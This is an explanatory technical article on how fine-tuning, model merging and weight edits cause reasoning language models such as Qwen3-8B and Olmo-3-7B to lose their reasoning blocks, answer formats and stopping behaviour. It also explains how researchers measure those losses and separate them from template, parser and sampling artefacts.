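# How fine-tuning and weight edits make language models lose output formats, instruction following and stopping

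## Reasoning blocks, answer formats and stopping: how they work and where they come from

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers inside it. Developers train the weights in several stages before releasing a model, and people who download it often change them again to train it in chemistry, combine it with another model or correct a single fact. After such a change, the model may retain its knowledge but stop separating its reasoning from its answer, fail to use the answer format the user requested, or generate text without stopping.

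### One exchange, token by token

A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning before its final answer. Suppose a user asks one to add 17 and 25 and put the result in a box. The table shows the full sequence in the format of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It groups ordinary words together and describes the special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure.

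| Tokens, in order | Written by | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message, the word "user", line break | Chat template | Names the speaker |
| "What is 17 + 25? Put the result in a box." | User | Asks the question |
| Marker that closes a message, line break | Chat template | Ends the question |
| Marker that opens a message, the word "assistant", line break | Chat template | Cues a reply |
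| Opening think tag | Model | Starts the reasoning block |
| "17 + 20 = 37, and 37 + 5 = 42." | Model | Reasoning |
| Closing think tag | Model | Ends the reasoning block |
| `\boxed{42}` | Model | Final answer, in LaTeX's box command |
| Marker that closes a message | Model | End token: generation stops |

The chat template is the fixed pattern that wraps each message before the model reads it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints the code of a typical template, which adds the markers and role names, then leaves an assistant message open for the model to fill. In this template, the marker that closes every message also ends generation when the model produces it.

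Reasoning formats differ between model families. According to *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-8B has to write both think tags, whereas Olmo-3-7B's template inserts the opening one. Olmo therefore cannot omit the opening tag, though it can still fail to close the block. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use an "analysis" channel and a "final" channel instead of tags. Among recent releases, Qwen3.8-27B has a template argument that switches reasoning on and off, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and relies on a separate prompt encoder (*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, 2026).

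The same exchange can break in four ways. In the first, the model writes the boxed 42 straight after the assistant cue, with no reasoning block. In the second, it writes both think tags with nothing between them, then the answer. Both replies are correct, and a user who sees only the final answer would notice nothing wrong. In the third, the model opens the block and works out the sum but never writes the closing tag, so a program can't find where the reasoning ends. As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RAIN-Merging*, one result is that reasoning spills into the answer and breaks constraints such as a length limit. In the fourth, the reply is correct up to and including the box, but the model never writes the end token. It checks the sum again, makes up a new problem or repeats the box until the program cuts it off. Twist and colleagues call the first three failures missing, empty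 and truncated reasoning, and they also count a block that runs into the length limit as truncated.

### Ordinary predictions, and the software that relies on them

A model opens a reasoning block, formats an answer and stops through the same mechanism that produces the rest of its text. It generates a think tag or an end token because that token had a high probability at that position. Once a tag is in the sequence, it influences what follows as any other token does.

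A closing think tag moves the model on to its answer wherever the tag appears, even when someone else has inserted it. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They had five open models reason about multiple-choice questions, cut each reasoning trace at fixed points, forced the reasoning to end there and measured the probabilities of the next token. To end the Qwen3 models' reasoning, they inserted a sentence about limited time and a closing think tag; the tag alone gave comparable results. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 38.4% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond with an empty reasoning block and 62.5% with its full reasoning.

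Software outside the model, however, treats these tokens as fixed signals. Serving engines, the programs that run a model for many users, use a parser to split the output at the delimiters. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* documents a separate field for the reasoning, and SGLang's *Reasoning Parser* lists a different parser for each model family, because Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss do not use the common think tags. Tool use depends on the split too. In NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, the engine first separates the reasoning and then looks for tool calls in what remains, so a call that follows an unclosed block may never reach the tool.

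Parser bugs can also make a model's output format look broken. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vLLM parser that searched the entire prompt for a closing tag and could mistake one from an earlier turn for the end of the current reasoning. Another bug silently dropped text whenever several tokens arrived at once across the edge of a block, which made the output look exactly as if the model had misused its special tokens. The report also warns that a mismatch between the deployed and training templates as small as a missing newline or a trailing space can seriously degrade a model. Researchers need to rule out these causes before attributing a broken format to a change in weights.

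A grader is the program that marks answers, in training or in a benchmark. For mathematics it commonly looks for the box, because a rule can then compare the contents with the reference answer. Using the wrong format can greatly lower a model's score. Ballon and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, but Qwen3-8B used a box in about 27% of cases. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 33.6% in those cases and 71.6% in the rest. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, which compared the probabilities of bare letters at the first position after the reasoning. When the model is about to open a box there, those probabilities poorly predict the letter it would have put inside. Option A scored highest in 68% of the boxed cases on MMLU-Pro, against 11% of the others.

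The serving engine also needs the end token, because it otherwise stops only at a preset maximum number of tokens. Ballon and colleagues set that maximum at 28,000 for the Qwen3 models. The reply in the table is a few dozen tokens long, so without its end token the same sum could take several hundred times as much computation.

Chat software also relies on the block to handle long conversations. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that a marked-off block lets the software keep or drop earlier reasoning without changing the rest of the history, and lets developers reward the final output separately during training. Monitors, which are programs or models that check the reasoning for signs of error or misconduct, use the block too. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives easier interpretation and later analysis as a reason for requiring the tags. A monitor that takes its input from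 the reasoning field receives nothing when the block is missing or empty, even if the answer looks normal.

### Where models learn these behaviours

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to continue text. A pretrained-only model has seen a token that marks the end of a document, which gives it a rudimentary way to stop, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model asked about the capital of France might continue with questions about Germany and Italy. However, some models now see instruction data or chat formatting before instruction tuning begins. The pretrained-only model in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens after its main pretraining, and two instruction datasets supply 1.1% and 5.0% of that mix. The developers of PLaMo 2 used their chat separator token in pretraining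 itself, and *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) credits this with some chat ability before any instruction tuning.

A model can learn think tags much later than the knowledge it will write between them. The Laguna developers gave the tags random vectors before pretraining and left them untrained until a middle stage of roughly 60 billion tokens. In the larger model, M.1, the mismatch between these vectors and those of ordinary tokens destabilised training. The developers fixed this by initialising each tag's vector to the average of its pieces' vectors and training for 100 steps with most of the network frozen.

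Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses in the chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a small exercise that instruction-tunes OLMo-2-1B and shows sample outputs every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and ends them with the end token. A short round of training can therefore teach at least this small model to stop.

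Many smaller reasoning models learn to produce the reasoning block by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output or token probabilities. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the flagship models: supervised training on examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a stage that adds a mode without reasoning, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters are instead distilled from the flagships, which gives them both modes in about a tenth of the computing time. In the training examples for the mode without reasoning, an empty block precedes the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that the template inserts this empty block when the user switches reasoning off. An empty block in Qwen3 is therefore a fault only when the user wanted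 reasoning.

The remaining route is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI took a pretrained-only model, described the tags in the prompt and added two rewards with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The format reward checks only whether the tags are in place. Other developers weight it less. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, even if the answer is wrong. The format seems easy to learn. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that the format reward in one project reached its maximum within about 60 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. The survey also notes that nobody had rigorously tested what the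 format reward contributes.

A model rewarded for using reasoning tags can still be poor at following other instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check were followed. An intermediate model trained on a few thousand supervised conversational examples scored 71.7%, but it scored only 59.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. The finished DeepSeek-R1, after further supervised and reinforcement learning stages, scored 83.3% on IFEval and 79.8% on AIME. Models learn to keep to a reasoning format and to follow a user's instructions separately, and a later weight change may damage one ability without the other.

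### The fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning and most later customisation, shows the model a prompt $x$ and a target response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training lowers a loss that adds up one term per token. *OpenRLHF* (2024) gives the plain sum; with a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that do not, it becomes

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

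where $\phi$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training raises the probability of each counted token at its position, and since probabilities add up to one, the alternatives at that position lose.

In the worked example, the end token and each think tag contribute one term each to the sum, alongside the terms for the words and digits. The sum has no separate term for "format" or "stopping". A masked token has no term, so the data do not teach the model to produce it. Developers normally mask the prompt, because the model should learn to write responses and not user questions, and the training code for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also masks the results of tool calls. If the mask also covers the end token, by design or by accident,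 the examples do not teach the model to stop.

Training on the unmasked tokens can still change the probability of a masked one, because all predictions share the same weights. The model also still uses masked tokens as context for the tokens after them.

### Ways of changing the weights

Full fine-tuning can update every weight. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Both methods use the same loss, so any behavior the loss doesn't cover in full fine-tuning is also not covered in LoRA.

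Merging needs no training. It starts from two models that share an ancestor with weights $\theta_B$, for instance a reasoning model $\theta_R$ and an instruction-tuned model $\theta_I$. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor is a task vector. The simplest merge adds a scaled task vector to the other model:

$$\Delta_I = \theta_I - \theta_B, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_R + \lambda \Delta_I$$

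The factor $\lambda$ sets how much of the second model is added. Huang and colleagues use this method to improve instruction following in reasoning models. They note that it can disrupt the think tags, because the instruction-tuned model writes only answers and its task vector contains no information about the tags.

Two further kinds of change are more local. A knowledge edit alters a small set of weights to change the model's answer about one stored fact, and should leave everything else unchanged. A hand-written edit uses no training examples of the new behaviour. Instead, someone decides which weights to alter and by what rule, such as scaling a component down or removing one direction from a set of matrices.

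Each of these changes should be judged against the starting model, which is the model as it was just before the change, whatever training it had already had. The term "base model" is ambiguous here because papers use it differently. DeepSeek-AI uses it for the pretrained-only DeepSeek-V3-Base, Huang and colleagues use it for the common ancestor of two models, and Twist and colleagues write of preserving "base model capabilities" when they fine-tune models that already reason. Qwen3-8B is a finished reasoning model, so if its reasoning block is missing after fine-tuning, that is a loss. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen3-8B-Base instead starts from a pretrained-only model, which has not had the training that makes Qwen3-8B write the block reliably.

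## How the loss of format and stopping is measured

An accuracy score alone cannot distinguish lost knowledge from lost format, because a grader gives zero both to a wrong answer and to a right answer it cannot find. Researchers therefore separately measure the reasoning block, the form of the answer and how the output ends.

### Counting reasoning blocks

Twist and colleagues sort outputs into four classes, according to whether the reasoning is missing, empty, truncated or valid. Valid outputs have a complete, non-empty reasoning block that a parser can separate from the answer. Each class's rate is its share of all outputs, so the four rates add up to 100%. To check the sorting, they labelled 100 outputs by hand, and their parser's results matched every label.

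These rates measure only structure. A reasoning block full of nonsense counts as valid, and so does a sound one that had no influence on the answer. The truncated rate also combines outputs that reached the token limit with outputs where the model wrote its end token in the middle of its reasoning. After fine-tuning on chemistry answers without reasoning, Olmo-3-7B produced truncated blocks in 41.8% of its outputs on chemistry questions, and nearly all of those outputs (39.8% of the total) reached the token limit. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 55.1% were truncated but only 0.4% reached the limit. In the other truncated outputs, the model had written its end token too early.

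Twist and colleagues also compute accuracy among the valid outputs alone. If $v$ is the valid reasoning rate, $a_v$ the accuracy among valid outputs and $a_i$ the accuracy among invalid ones, overall accuracy is

$$a = v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_i$$

If $v$ falls and $a_v$ holds steady, the model reasons less often, but about as well as before when it does. If both fall, its reasoning has probably got worse too. $a_v$ is left out when ten or fewer outputs are valid, because a figure based on so few answers is unstable.

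### A worked example: Qwen3-8B on GSM8K

The same chemistry data, with an empty reasoning block in each training example, left Qwen3-8B with 60% valid reasoning on GSM8K. It answered 98% of those questions correctly and 80% overall. The accuracy among the invalid outputs follows:

$$a_i = \frac{0.80 - 0.60 \times 0.98}{0.40} = 0.53$$

The less rounded figures (60.2%, 98.4% and 79.5%) give 51%.

Restoring the block everywhere would not necessarily bring accuracy to 98%, because the model may keep its block mainly on easier questions. The starting model scored only 95.3% on the same 256 questions, with a valid block in 98.4% of its outputs. When Twist and colleagues left the empty block out of the training loss, the fine-tuned model kept a valid block in almost every output and scored 96.5%, which is a better guide to how much the block affects accuracy here.

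*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives a clear example of this selection effect. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, finished only 6.7% of its answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all of them correct. After weight edits that made it finish far more often, accuracy among finished answers fell to between 77% and 85%, while overall accuracy rose from 6.7% to more than 50%. The edited models also finished problems on which the original model had never reached an answer.

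The 51% for Qwen3-8B is itself an average over two very different groups. In the starting model's results, overall accuracy equals the valid rate times the accuracy among valid outputs, so its truncated outputs must have scored zero. If that also held after fine-tuning, the rest of the correct answers came from outputs with an empty block:

| Reasoning block | Share before fine-tuning | Share after | Correct after, as a share of all outputs |
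|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.4% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Empty | 0% | 21.7% | 20.3% (inferred) |
| Missing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Truncated | 1.6% | 18.2% | 0% (inferred) |

On this reading, the model was right about 93% of the time when it left the block empty, and nearly all of the fall from 95.3% to 79.5% comes from blocks that it opened and never closed. A report that gave only the valid rate would suggest that the loss of reasoning caused the fall, even though the model could usually solve these easy problems without it.

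### Instructions and answer formats

In IFEval's strict test, a program checks each instruction against the response exactly as the model wrote it. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, defines two scores for this test. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose response follows every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed. A response that follows two of three instructions therefore scores zero at prompt level and two thirds at instruction level. Papers often report only one of these scores, and the two are not comparable.

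Strict checking can fail a response over a minor formatting difference. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, gives an example in which a user asks for an email that ends with a particular postscript. The model writes the postscript in bold, and the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. The loose test therefore also checks altered copies of the response and accepts the response if any copy passes. *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the alterations, which include removing markdown emphasis and dropping the first or last line. The loose test also passes some responses that don't follow the instruction, so its score is meant to complement the strict one.

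Neither test measures the quality of the response. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B on short factual answers and then asked it for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, about going to vote. It replied with one eight-word sentence, which failed because it began with a capital "P". With a lowercase "p", the sentence would have met the lowercase constraint but still not have been a letter to a friend. *Jais 2* partly addresses this by giving a score of zero to any response that is in the wrong language or repeats itself excessively, regardless of what else it gets right.

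For questions with a single correct answer, the usual measure of lost format is the share of outputs from which a parser can extract no answer. Shi and colleagues found that this share rose from 6% to 45% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, after this kind of fine-tuning. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed, but they computed it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model never had to write an answer in the right format. Teacher forcing, which is common in tests of knowledge edits, hides lost formats and endless output for the same reason.

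A parser can extract an answer from almost every response and still extract the wrong one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) scored one set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A rule that looked for phrases such as "the answer is", or for an equals sign, gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. If a model answers correctly and then runs on into a new problem, the last-number rule takes its number from the new problem.

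### Strict and lenient grading

The same choice arises whenever a model gives a correct answer in the wrong format. Strict grading counts the answer as wrong, while lenient grading looks for it anywhere in the output. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small TinyLlama model was fine-tuned with LoRA to classify security logs. On 50 examples, the model's accuracy at naming the type of threat was 0% under a strict parser and 76% under a lenient one, from identical outputs. The strict parser had discarded every line that the model labelled "Threat Type". Accuracy on severity was 58% under both parsers, because the model's label for that field matched the one the strict parser expected.

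Strict grading predicts whether software that depends on the format will work, so a score of 0% is accurate for a service that uses the strict parser. Lenient grading tests whether the model can still produce the right answer. The difference between the two scores on the same outputs estimates how much of a loss is due to format. A paper that reports only one score can easily mislead a reader who needs the other. Twist and colleagues asked for answers in a box but accepted common alternatives, so their accuracy figures would not reveal that a model had stopped using the box. Kundu's main score counts only what follows the last closing think tag, so a correct result inside an unclosed block earns nothing.

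Lenient grading can lower a score as well as raise it. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a relaxed parser cut the share of unreadable outputs from 58.3% to 1.9%, and accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. But accuracy on one group of true claims fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because the strict parser had been discarding wrong answers in that group instead of counting them as errors.

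Counting every unextracted answer as wrong avoids that problem, but it makes a change in format look like a change in ability. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models cope with compressed language, guards against this by not reporting a gain in accuracy over a baseline if the parser could read fewer than 95% of the baseline's answers, because the apparent gain may only mean that shorter outputs are easier to parse. The baseline fell below 95% in 45 of the study's 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

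### Measuring whether a model stops

The limit rate is the share of outputs cut off at the maximum number of tokens. It is easy to record, but it does not show why outputs reached the limit, and it misses the opposite fault of stopping too early, as Olmo-3-7B did on GSM8K.

A loop test checks the text itself for repetition. In Kundu's version, an answer loops if its last 200 characters occur at least three times in its last 20,000, or if one repeated run of words fills at least a quarter of that stretch. On MATH-500, 93.3% of the unmodified Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers reached the length limit and 89.7% looped, so the two measures nearly agreed. After the edits, 29% to 39% of answers still reached the limit, but only 1% to 7% looped. The other answers that reached the limit were long, non-repeating reasoning that was cut off before it finished.

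The loop test detects only exact repetition, so it would miss a model that keeps rechecking the same sum in new words. The thresholds are also one researcher's choice. Together, the two measures still separate a model that is stuck from one that only writes at length, and these problems probably need different remedies.

### Apparent losses that do not lie in the weights

Many things besides a change in weights can remove a reasoning block or a boxed answer, and the chat template is a common one. The default template of Qwen3.5-0.8B switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block. When Kundu first ran the model that way on four easy problems, none of 256 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. With reasoning switched on, 101 of 256 did. A researcher who tested the starting model with reasoning on and the modified model with the default template would conclude that the modification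 had removed the reasoning and stopped the looping, even if it had done neither.

A template can also hide a block that the model did write. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, rewarded models during reinforcement learning for using the right tags. Ordinary Qwen and Llama models learned to use them almost at once, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 seemed unable to. In February 2025, *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, by the project developer lewtun, traced the problem to the chat template. The template put the opening think tag into the prompt, so the tag was never part of the model's output. When the training code passed a finished reply back through the template, the template also deleted everything up to and including the closing tag. The check then searched for a pair of tags in text that contained neither. When asked for 1 + 1, the model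 had reasoned, written the closing tag and boxed the answer 2. One contributor's fix was to put the opening tag back in front of the raw output before checking it.

Sampling settings also affect the results. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most probable tokens when it picks the next one, and a low temperature makes some models more likely to repeat themselves. Kundu found that at a temperature of 1.0, the unmodified Qwen3.5-0.8B reached the token limit in 80.4% of MATH-500 answers and scored 19.6%. At 0.6, it reached the limit in 92.2% of answers and scored 7.8%. Testing this model at 1.0 before fine-tuning and at 0.6 afterwards would therefore show a loss of about 12 points even if the weights had not changed.

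A low token cap can imitate almost any failure. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning switched off and changed only the cap:

| Maximum new tokens | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, the model used all its tokens inside the reasoning block and never began an answer. Larger caps can also give misleading results. On Kundu's four easy problems, 75% of answers reached a cap of 8,192 tokens but only 39% reached 32,768, so roughly half of the answers that reached the lower cap would probably have ended by themselves.

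Finally, the starting model may never have had the behaviour that its modified version seems to have lost. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich et al., 2026) studied what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. Its baselines were six unmodified models, which answered 10,000 mathematics questions in at most 50 tokens each. The first prompt asked for the answer in the form `\boxed{ANSWER}`, and Qwen3-32B left out the box in 98.2% of its answers. Adding a worked example (1 + 1) reduced this to 38.6%, and a differently worded prompt with a worked example and the chat template reduced it to 0.2%. Qwen3-8B copied the word "ANSWER" into the box in 43.8% of its answers to the first prompt.

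The 38.6% was mostly due to the token cap. The prompt asked for only the answer, but Qwen3-32B often began to reason and ran out of tokens before it reached the box. On the second-hardest of five groups of questions, the share of answers without a box fell from 58.6% at 50 tokens to 2.6% at 1,024. On the hardest group, it fell from 75.2% to 34.6%, so even 1,024 tokens were too few for many of those questions. If a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B left out the box in 38.6% of answers in the 50-token setup, that would therefore not be evidence of damage.

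### A sound before-and-after test

The most important safeguard is to run the starting model through exactly the same test as the modified one. Published scores can't replace this run, and a released model may not follow its own format. Before Twist and colleagues did any fine-tuning, Llama-R1-8B lacked a reasoning block in 42.6% of its outputs on the chemistry questions, and Qwen3-8B's was truncated in 27.0%. Released models also differ widely in how often a pattern-matching parser can read their answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on the easy version of the science test ARC, the parser could not read 98.7% of answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 0.0% from the 9-billion-parameter one.

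Both runs need the same prompts, chat template, reasoning switch, sampling settings, token cap and serving software. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, the code that computes one part of the network, altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Running the starting model twice shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

The token cap should be high enough for the starting model to finish nearly all its answers, and a small separate set of questions is enough to find it. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K without reasoning, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of 1,319 answers. If the modified model reaches the cap more often than the starting model, rerunning it with a higher cap and testing for loops can show whether it is looping or only writing longer answers. Evaluators should keep the raw outputs with their special tokens, so that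 strict and lenient graders can both score them and a person can read a sample.

Where sampling is random, each question should have the same seed in both runs. Kundu derived each seed from the problem and the sample number alone, then calculated the uncertainty from the differences on each problem. Pairing the results also helps with the selection problem in the Qwen3-8B example. Shi and colleagues took the questions that the starting model had answered correctly and counted how many the fine-tuned models failed. Evaluators can do the same for reasoning blocks by checking what the modified model writes on the questions where the starting model wrote a valid block.

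## Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning: how the reasoning block disappears

Most question-and-answer data contain no reasoning blocks. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that written-out reasoning is expensive to collect from people and that many commercial models show only their final answers. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on such data trains it on targets that go straight to the answer. During fine-tuning, the model stops reliably producing valid reasoning blocks, even though its answers may still be correct. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse.

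### What the loss rewards at the first tokens

Fine-tuning examples without reasoning can either include an empty block, with an opening and a closing think tag and nothing between them, or omit the block so that the target begins with the answer. Both formats train the model to skip its reasoning, but at different tokens.

At each position the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the target token is $y$, the gradient of the loss at that position is

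$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against this gradient. The target's score rises, by more if the model thought it unlikely, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its probability. The token that the model most expected therefore loses the most.

The table applies this to a model that has to write both tags itself, as Qwen3-8B does. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the table leaves out line breaks.

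| Data format | Text so far | What the model expects | Target | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | Assistant cue | Opening think tag (0.98) | First word of the answer (0.001) | 6.9 | Opening tag becomes less likely |
| Empty block | Assistant cue | Opening think tag (0.98) | Opening think tag (0.98) | 0.02 | Almost none |
| Empty block | Opening think tag | First word of reasoning (0.90) | Closing think tag (0.001) | 6.9 | Closing the block at once becomes more likely |

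The words of the answer add more to the total loss than the single token where the model skips the reasoning, but they differ from example to example. Every example trains the model to skip the reasoning, so the gradients for skipping add up instead of partly cancelling. Once the model has learned to skip, the loss at that position is close to zero, and no example raises the probability of reasoning again.

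In Qwen3, an empty reasoning block already signals the model to answer without reasoning, so fine-tuning on empty blocks only has to teach the model to write the empty block itself. Olmo-3-7B's template supplies the opening tag, so fine-tuning can change only what the model writes inside the block and whether it closes the block.

### Four models, two data formats

Twist and colleagues tried both formats on four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA built Nemotron-7B from Qwen2.5-7B with supervised reasoning data.

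The training set held 2,674 chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a benchmark of scientific knowledge, in a version to which Shenfeld and colleagues had added explanations. Each target gives an explanation and then the final answer, with no think tags. A model that has lost its reasoning block may therefore still include an explanation in its answer.

Twist and colleagues trained with LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001 for three epochs (passes through the data). They ran every combination of model and format with two random seeds. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 Python problems from EvalPlus, a benchmark that runs the generated code against tests. They used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for the prompt and output together.

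The table gives results before training and at the last test (step 2,000). All values are percentages, and "valid" is the valid reasoning rate. An asterisk marks the format that the model's template produces when an example has no reasoning.

| Model | Training format | Chemistry: valid | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: valid | GSM8K: accuracy | Code: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 73.0 | 28.9 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
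| | Empty block* | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| | No block | 0.0 | 52.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 93.8 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 73.0 | 34.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| | Empty block | 0.0 | 51.4 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| | No block* | 0.0 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 57.4 | 32.4 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 91.4 |
| | Empty block | 70.9 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 93.2 |
| | No block* | 0.2 | 54.5 | 58.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
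| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 83.6 | 23.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| | Empty block | 61.5 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 88.3 |
| | No block* | 59.2 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 97.3 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B reproduced the format of their training data in every answer, leaving the reasoning block empty after training on empty blocks and omitting it after training without one. Accuracy in all four versions meanwhile rose to between 51% and 54% at the last test (Twist and colleagues' own summary gives 50–57%), so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

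Part of that rise probably has little to do with chemistry. Before training, Qwen3-8B never finished its reasoning in 27% of its outputs on these questions, a problem it avoids by skipping the reasoning. It was right in 39.6% of the outputs with a valid reasoning block. If it had answered the unfinished questions equally well, it would have scored about 40% without learning anything new. Those questions were probably harder than average, so the score would likely have been lower.

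With its default empty blocks, Qwen3-8B produced a valid block in only about 10% of chemistry outputs by step 400 and in none by step 700. Each step used four examples, so most outputs lacked a valid block before the model had seen every training question once.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-R1-8B produced a valid reasoning block in only 57% of its outputs. It produced one in 71% of chemistry outputs after training with empty blocks, and in almost none after training without them. The version trained with empty blocks also learned less chemistry, reaching 43% accuracy compared with 55% for the version trained without them.

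Olmo-3-7B lost its reasoning blocks more gradually, mostly by leaving them unclosed, and its chemistry accuracy had not improved by the last test. That accuracy had peaked earlier in training at 29.3% (in the no-block format), when 83.4% of the model's GSM8K outputs still had a valid block, compared with 44.9% at the end.

The models' default templates usually didn't represent missing reasoning in the safest way. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept far more valid blocks without its default empty block, whereas Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept more with an empty block, which is not their default. For Nemotron-7B, the choice made almost no difference. The default was clearly better only for Olmo-3-7B on code, where the model kept 97% valid reasoning, compared with 88% with empty blocks. A training script may apply the default without the user noticing, so two people who fine-tune the same model on the same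 questions can get very different results.

### Losses outside chemistry

None of the training questions were grade-school word problems or programming tasks, yet the loss of the reasoning block spread to both. The model computes its first output token with the same weights whatever the topic, and the assistant cue just before that token is always the same. But the question is also part of the context, and it can limit how far the change spreads. This is clearest in Nemotron-7B, which wrote no valid reasoning block on chemistry but almost always wrote one on GSM8K.

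The effect on accuracy varied as much as the effect on the block. Olmo-3-7B lost the most, with its GSM8K accuracy in the no-block format falling from 96.5% to 41.4%. Only 44.9% of its outputs had a valid block, and 92.2% of those were correct, so practically none of the others can have been correct ($0.449 \times 0.922 = 0.414$). Most of the others ended in the middle of the reasoning, before any answer. The training targets contain an end token but no closing tag, which can't be the whole explanation, because training on targets with complete, teacher-written reasoning blocks left this model with even more unclosed blocks.

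Llama-R1-8B lost accuracy even when it kept producing the reasoning block. After training with empty blocks, it produced a valid block for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy dropped from 85.9% to 70.1%. The version trained without blocks reasoned in only 58.6% of outputs and scored almost the same, 69.9%, so the missing block was not the main cause of the drop.

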